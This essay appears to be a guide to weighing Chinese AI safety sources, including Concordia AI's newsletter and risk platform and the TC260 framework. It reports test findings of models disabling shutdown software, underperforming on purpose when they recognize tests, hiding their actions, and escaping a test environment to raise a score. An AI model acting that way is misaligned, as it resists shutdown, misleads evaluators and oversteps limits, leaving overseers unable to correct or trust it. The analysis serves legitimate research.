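In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, published 34 tests of a new DeepSeek model. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it did so in 2%. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) calls the report an unusual public assessment of a domestic model by a Chinese group.

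Fangcun said that DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing or private access, and that it had used the same public connection as any customer. It also warned that the model often seemed to recognize the tests. Fangcun could still have a conflict of interest, for example if a rival paid for the work, but an outsider could check the results by running similar tests on the named model.

CAICT's tests are harder to use, although a ministry backs them. In July 2025 it tested 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium and four as lower. Ding notes that most results in CAICT's report don't identify the model. The report is therefore decent evidence that Chinese models have serious weaknesses, but poor evidence about any one company. A reader who discounted all "Chinese sources" equally would miss that difference and treat both groups like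 a company advertising its own product.

### Critics abroad

Harshness about Beijing doesn't make a foreign source reliable, though some readers trust it for that reason. Remler, for example, writes that China's AI governance framework "is not about safety in the Western sense" and calls it an instrument of political control. The political requirements he cites are real, but the national safety framework has also dealt with AI escaping human control since its first edition, so his denial is too strong.

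Remler used to work on AI policy at the US State Department. His employer, the Center for a New American Security, aims to "secure America's edge in emerging technologies". The report names its funder, Coefficient Giving, while Concordia does not name its consulting clients. None of this refutes Remler's claims, but they should go through the same steps as anyone else's.

The same arithmetic applies to critics. Suppose a think tank that specializes in warning about China would publish a given warning 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. That ratio of 1.5 to one raises a reader's estimate that the warning is true from 50% to 60%, a slightly smaller increase than the Beijing author's praise produced.

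### Care for authors in China

If a reader emails an author in Beijing to ask what a report left out, the author has to refuse, pretend not to understand, or answer in a message that the police might read. Answering could be a crime if the question concerns an unpublished draft or test result. Questions about published work are safer, and an author who doesn't reply shouldn't get a second email.

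Quotations need the same care. It is fair to quote published words with their qualifications, but not a remark from a dinner or a closed workshop, even if it seems harmless or flatters the speaker. The economist Gao Shanwen got into trouble for a single guess about growth. Leaving out the name may not help much, because "a researcher at a Beijing AI safety group" could describe only a few dozen people. Someone who agrees to be quoted should first see the exact wording and the sentence around it.

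Readers who publish their conclusions should also present them as their own. Writing that Concordia "hints" at a cover-up attributes to its staff an accusation they never made, and an official may hold it against them even though the foreign writer was guessing. It is safer, and more accurate, to write that Concordia doesn't discuss the matter and that other evidence points to a cover-up. The authorities also sometimes approach foreign scholars' contacts in China, so thanking a Beijing researcher by name in a hostile report may lead them to that researcher.

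## Two Concordia publications of 2026, read step by step

Two of Concordia's 2026 publications are good test cases for this procedure because they need different checks. The 23 September newsletter interprets an official document that anyone can read. The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform publishes measurements, so its readers have to judge the tests behind them.

### A framework on the eve of a summit

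Concordia AI published its twenty-ninth regular newsletter the day before Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington. Gabriel Wagner wrote the issue, titled "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". The subtitle lists the third edition of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, "Pacing the Frontier", and talks between China and the US on AI.

The standards committee TC260, which published the framework, had admitted Concordia to a working group on AI safety that spring. This doesn't mean that Concordia helped write the framework. Readers can look for its name in the acknowledgements, on page 48 of the Chinese text and page 130 of the English.

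The Chinese original is unusually easy to check because TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes an English version. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the framework was released at the opening of China's cybersecurity week in Jinan. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the notice on the state news agency's website, gives the date as 14 September and reports that TC260 drafted the text with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the CAC. The framework is guidance and has no penalties of its own, but it shows what the regulator wants companies to think about.

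The drafters write frankly about loss of control. In the preface they describe AI that has begun to improve itself, and they call for vigilance over whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. One of their five principles is that AI must always remain under human control. They also want agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic risks.

A boxed passage describes behaviour that people in the industry have reported. Some models refused to shut down, and altered or disabled the script that would have stopped them. Others recognized that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. Models also broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. The drafters don't name any of the models or their developers.

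They criticize open and closed models alike. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and nobody can then repair every copy. The developer of a closed model sets its safety rules alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them.

Three other passages fit less well with the idea of a shared safety concern. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority". It accuses "individual countries" of maliciously cutting off the world's AI supply chain through export controls and other coercive measures, and lists this as a security risk. It also warns that attackers could make a model produce "illegal information", which in Chinese law covers incitement to subversion and separatism as well as the bomb recipes a foreign reader might think of.

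The concern about loss of control wasn't new either. A year earlier, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had found growing worry about it in the second edition, alongside the party's "unwavering focus" on information content. Each edition has come out in September, so the release ten days before the summit may have had more to do with the usual schedule than with diplomacy.

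Officials have also admitted some of the framework's practical limits. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an explainer on China National Radio's website, quotes Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's technical support centre. Wang said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. An author in Beijing can report this weakness by quoting the regulator's own staff, so if a report on the framework leaves it out, fear is probably not the reason.

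### The minister's essay and the spokesman's remark

The framework gives only part of the official view. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay that month in Cybersecurity Magazine, a journal affiliated with the CAC. According to Lee, he listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic audio and video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare". He wrote that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest.

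Western governments also worry about fake videos of politicians, but Chen's remedies are more distinctive. He wanted stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology. He didn't propose slowing development.

The foreign ministry made its "fear-mongering" remark on 14 September, the day TC260 released the framework. By then, a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade had spread widely online, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had repeated their calls for America to coordinate an AI slowdown with China. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said American discourse "will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a Fortune article that ChinaTechNews republished.

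Lee writes that the ministry dismissed the idea of a slowdown, but in the quoted words Guo attacks only the way Americans were talking about AI. A government that objects to the tone of a debate can still agree to talks, as Beijing did later that month. According to the Fortune article, many in China also saw the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead. Officials who held that view could warn about uncontrollable AI in their own framework and still resent a similar warning from an American company.

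Lee thinks Americans mostly argue about safety versus speed, while the main argument in China is about control versus speed. By control she means the party's command over information, data and social order. She acknowledges that a smaller Chinese community works on frontier risk, but thinks it has far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

This explains Chen's essay well, but it explains the framework less well. The CAC, which Lee puts on the "control" side, supervised a text that makes loss of control one of its main concerns. Lee does say that the regulator's "latest governance framework" recognizes this risk and the misuse of AI in biology. But the Chinese news story she links to is from 1 September, two weeks before TC260 released the third edition, so it can't confirm what that edition contains. Concordia's issue of 10 September carried the headline "China's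 AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" and probably covered the same earlier announcement.

### What Concordia chose to highlight

Concordia's title presents the framework as a guide to the summit, which draws attention to subjects on which Washington and Beijing might agree, most obviously loss of control. Readers should also check whether the issue covers the framework's less diplomatic passages, especially the complaint about export controls and the meaning of "illegal information". If it leaves them out, Concordia has made the framework look more like a Western safety document than it is.

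Titles show what the writers most wanted readers to notice, though not everything an issue contains. Concordia published five posts in September and October. Besides the two already mentioned, one was about whether it was safe for China to release its best models openly. Another covered the talks after the summit, experts' draft AI laws and safety funding, and the last was mainly about China's new export controls on AI. These titles fill several gaps in a short account of the framework. The post on open models, for example, discusses a danger that TC260 also describes.

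None of the five titles or subtitles mentions Chen, his ministry or political security. The essay could still appear inside an issue, perhaps among the "three signals ahead of China-US talks" that Concordia promised on 10 September. But a subscriber who read only the headlines would not learn that the minister of state security had ranked AI's threat to the political order first.

The law probably doesn't explain this. Chen published his essay under his own name, and an accurate summary of it discloses nothing secret. Commenting on the essay is more awkward than summarizing it, because a safety organization would have to consider whether protecting the party's rule belongs in AI safety. Concordia may also have thought the essay would be of little interest to readers who follow frontier risk.

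The American slowdown proposals did make the headlines. "Pacing the Frontier" also appears in the title of a think-tank report, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which urged the two governments to discuss the idea in September. Concordia's subtitle very probably refers to the same debate, and if so, Concordia raised the subject nine days after Guo's remark.

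Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), an issue from the spring, summarizes the views of experts who argue that only China and the United States can bring the world to an effective agreement on AI. They warn that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. A reader can accept that these experts hold such views, but they are only a selection of Chinese experts, and their optimism isn't evidence of what China's leadership will do.

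### The autumn visits to America

In October, Concordia's staff discussed slower AI development in person with Americans. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a Politico report of 18 November. Concordia's delegation visited OpenAI and took part in an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and in events around the United Nations General Assembly. Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic didn't respond to requests for comment.

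Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng described the conversations, including those about coordinating a slowdown, under their own names. They evidently thought this was safe, even though their foreign ministry had scorned the American debate two months earlier. The two governments had since agreed on an AI dialogue, which probably helped, because a private group that discusses the same risks can present its work as support for official policy.

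The visits show less about what the two can recommend. The Americans asked whether China would slow down if the United States did, and Maxwell doesn't report an answer from Ng. Ng could have said accurately and safely that Beijing hadn't agreed to a slowdown, but saying that Beijing should agree would have put a small company on record against its government's position.

Calling for talks is much easier. A scholar's article from Tsinghua CISS finds "encouraging signs" that the two countries are converging on the importance of AI safety, and notes that the heads of Chinese AI companies have begun to discuss artificial general intelligence in public. Concordia's staff went somewhat further by exploring a slowdown, but they did so in America and in English, which doesn't tell us whether they could campaign for one in Chinese.

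Readers can accept the account of the framework's contents in Concordia's September newsletter, after checking any important passage against TC260's English version. They should discount the idea that a technical committee's text shows what Xi would offer Trump. Neither side agreed to slow anything down. On political security, they should read Chen's essay itself, which the newsletter Sinocism has translated, and Lee's account of the institutions behind it.

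### What the monitoring platform measures

Concordia built the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and often lack independent checks, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Outsiders usually test models only once, so their results don't show change over time. Jewish World Review, citing Concordia, notes that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety results with a release over the past year.

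That figure looks far better than the American count, which found safety reports for only 3.6% of Chinese model releases. Both can be true because Concordia's figure counts developers rather than releases, so a developer that publishes results for one model out of twenty counts fully in it but hardly counts in the American figure.

The first version of the platform tracked 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Version 2.0, from July 2026, added manipulation to the original fields of cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia publishes a risk index for each field alongside the scores for capability and safety.

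Concordia AI reported on 29 May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. On 12 August it announced that "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". An index that reflects both ability and safety can rise even while safeguards improve, so the August announcement does not establish that safeguards collapsed over the summer, though that is possible.

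As an illustration, suppose the index is a model's capability score multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it fails to refuse. This formula and the numbers below are invented, not Concordia's.

| Invented model | Capability score | Dangerous requests it refuses | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring model | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Summer model | 60 | 70% | 18 |
| Weaker model with poor safeguards | 30 | 40% | 18 |

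The summer model refuses more dangerous requests than the spring model, but it is three times as capable, so its index is more than twice as high. Both of Concordia's announcements could therefore be true. An index can rise even faster if its formula gives extra weight to abilities above a certain threshold.

Version 2.0 is another possible cause of the rise, since it came between the May report and the August update. If Concordia changed its tests or formula in July, that could explain some of the rise. A reader can check this by looking for older models that Concordia scored under both versions. If their indices stayed about the same, the rise among newer models is probably real.

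It also matters which threshold the models crossed. The risk framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory has "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. A headline about a "key threshold" could refer to either kind of line, or to a different cut-off in the platform's own formula.

### Which scores outsiders can check

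Outsiders can repeat tests most easily on open-weight models, which include many of the leading Chinese ones. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same version of DeepSeek or Qwen and run any public test on it, even years later. OpenAI and Anthropic can change or withdraw their closed models at any time, so a tester who gets a different score a few months later may have tested a different system.

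Some tests are harder to repeat. Concordia has good reason not to publish prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, since they could help an attacker, and the Chinese rules on software flaws may also restrict their publication. Outsiders can still write their own prompts of the same kind and see whether the models rank in a similar order. A similar ranking would be good support for Concordia's results, even if the exact scores differed.

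A model that recognizes when it is being tested, like the models in TC260's boxed passage, could make a risk index understate its danger. If it hides its abilities, its capability score will be too low, and if it behaves well only during tests, its safety score will be too high.

### Chinese models in Concordia's tests and in foreign ones

There is little sign that Concordia protects Chinese companies by scoring their models more favourably than foreign tests do. It gives Chinese models lower safety scores than the best American models, and the joint British and American tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 also found weak safeguards. Because the methods differ, these results agree only in their general direction.

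The risk index is less useful for this comparison. In the table above, the summer model and the weaker model have the same index, although the weaker one refuses far fewer dangerous requests. Chinese models are generally some months behind American ones in ability, which could lower their indices even where their safeguards are worse. The safety score is a better guide to how careful a developer has been, while judging how much harm a model could do requires both scores.

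Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates companies on what they promise and disclose. It credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework and solid tests of dangerous abilities, but urges the company to replace qualitative limits with numerical ones and to restore a commitment on pausing that it had weakened. Concordia's first findings, which concern the models themselves, put Claude models at consistently low risk. These results are compatible because a company can release a well-behaved model while its plans for the next one remain vague.

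A better comparison may soon be possible. The subtitle of Concordia's 29 October newsletter includes "Kimi curbs cyber offense". If Moonshot's new restrictions work, Kimi's safety score for cyberattacks should improve both on Concordia's platform and in foreign tests. If it improves only on Concordia's platform, that would be a reason to look closely at the platform's tests.

### Political content and the platform

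None of the platform's risk fields covers political censorship. The closest, manipulation, concerns a model's ability to influence people, so refusing to discuss Tiananmen or Xi should not affect a Chinese model's score. By contrast, the American testing centre and CAICT have both tested how models handle politics.

Leaving out political content makes Concordia's scores more useful to foreigners. If the platform rewarded obedience to Chinese content rules, a high safety score could mean that a model was good at refusing to give bomb recipes, good at avoiding politics, or both. Concordia would also have no good way to score political content, because it could hardly mark a model down for censorship while based in Beijing, and foreign readers would stop trusting the scores if it marked a model up for it.

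Readers can accept the platform as fair evidence about the dangers it tests for, especially where Chinese open-weight models do badly and an outsider can repeat the test. Small differences between models deserve little weight, and so does any jump in the index between May and August until Concordia's scores for the same models under both versions confirm it. Because Concordia doesn't name its consulting clients, an unusually good score for one Chinese developer needs confirmation from a tester that the developer doesn't pay. Readers need other tests to learn how a model handles politics.
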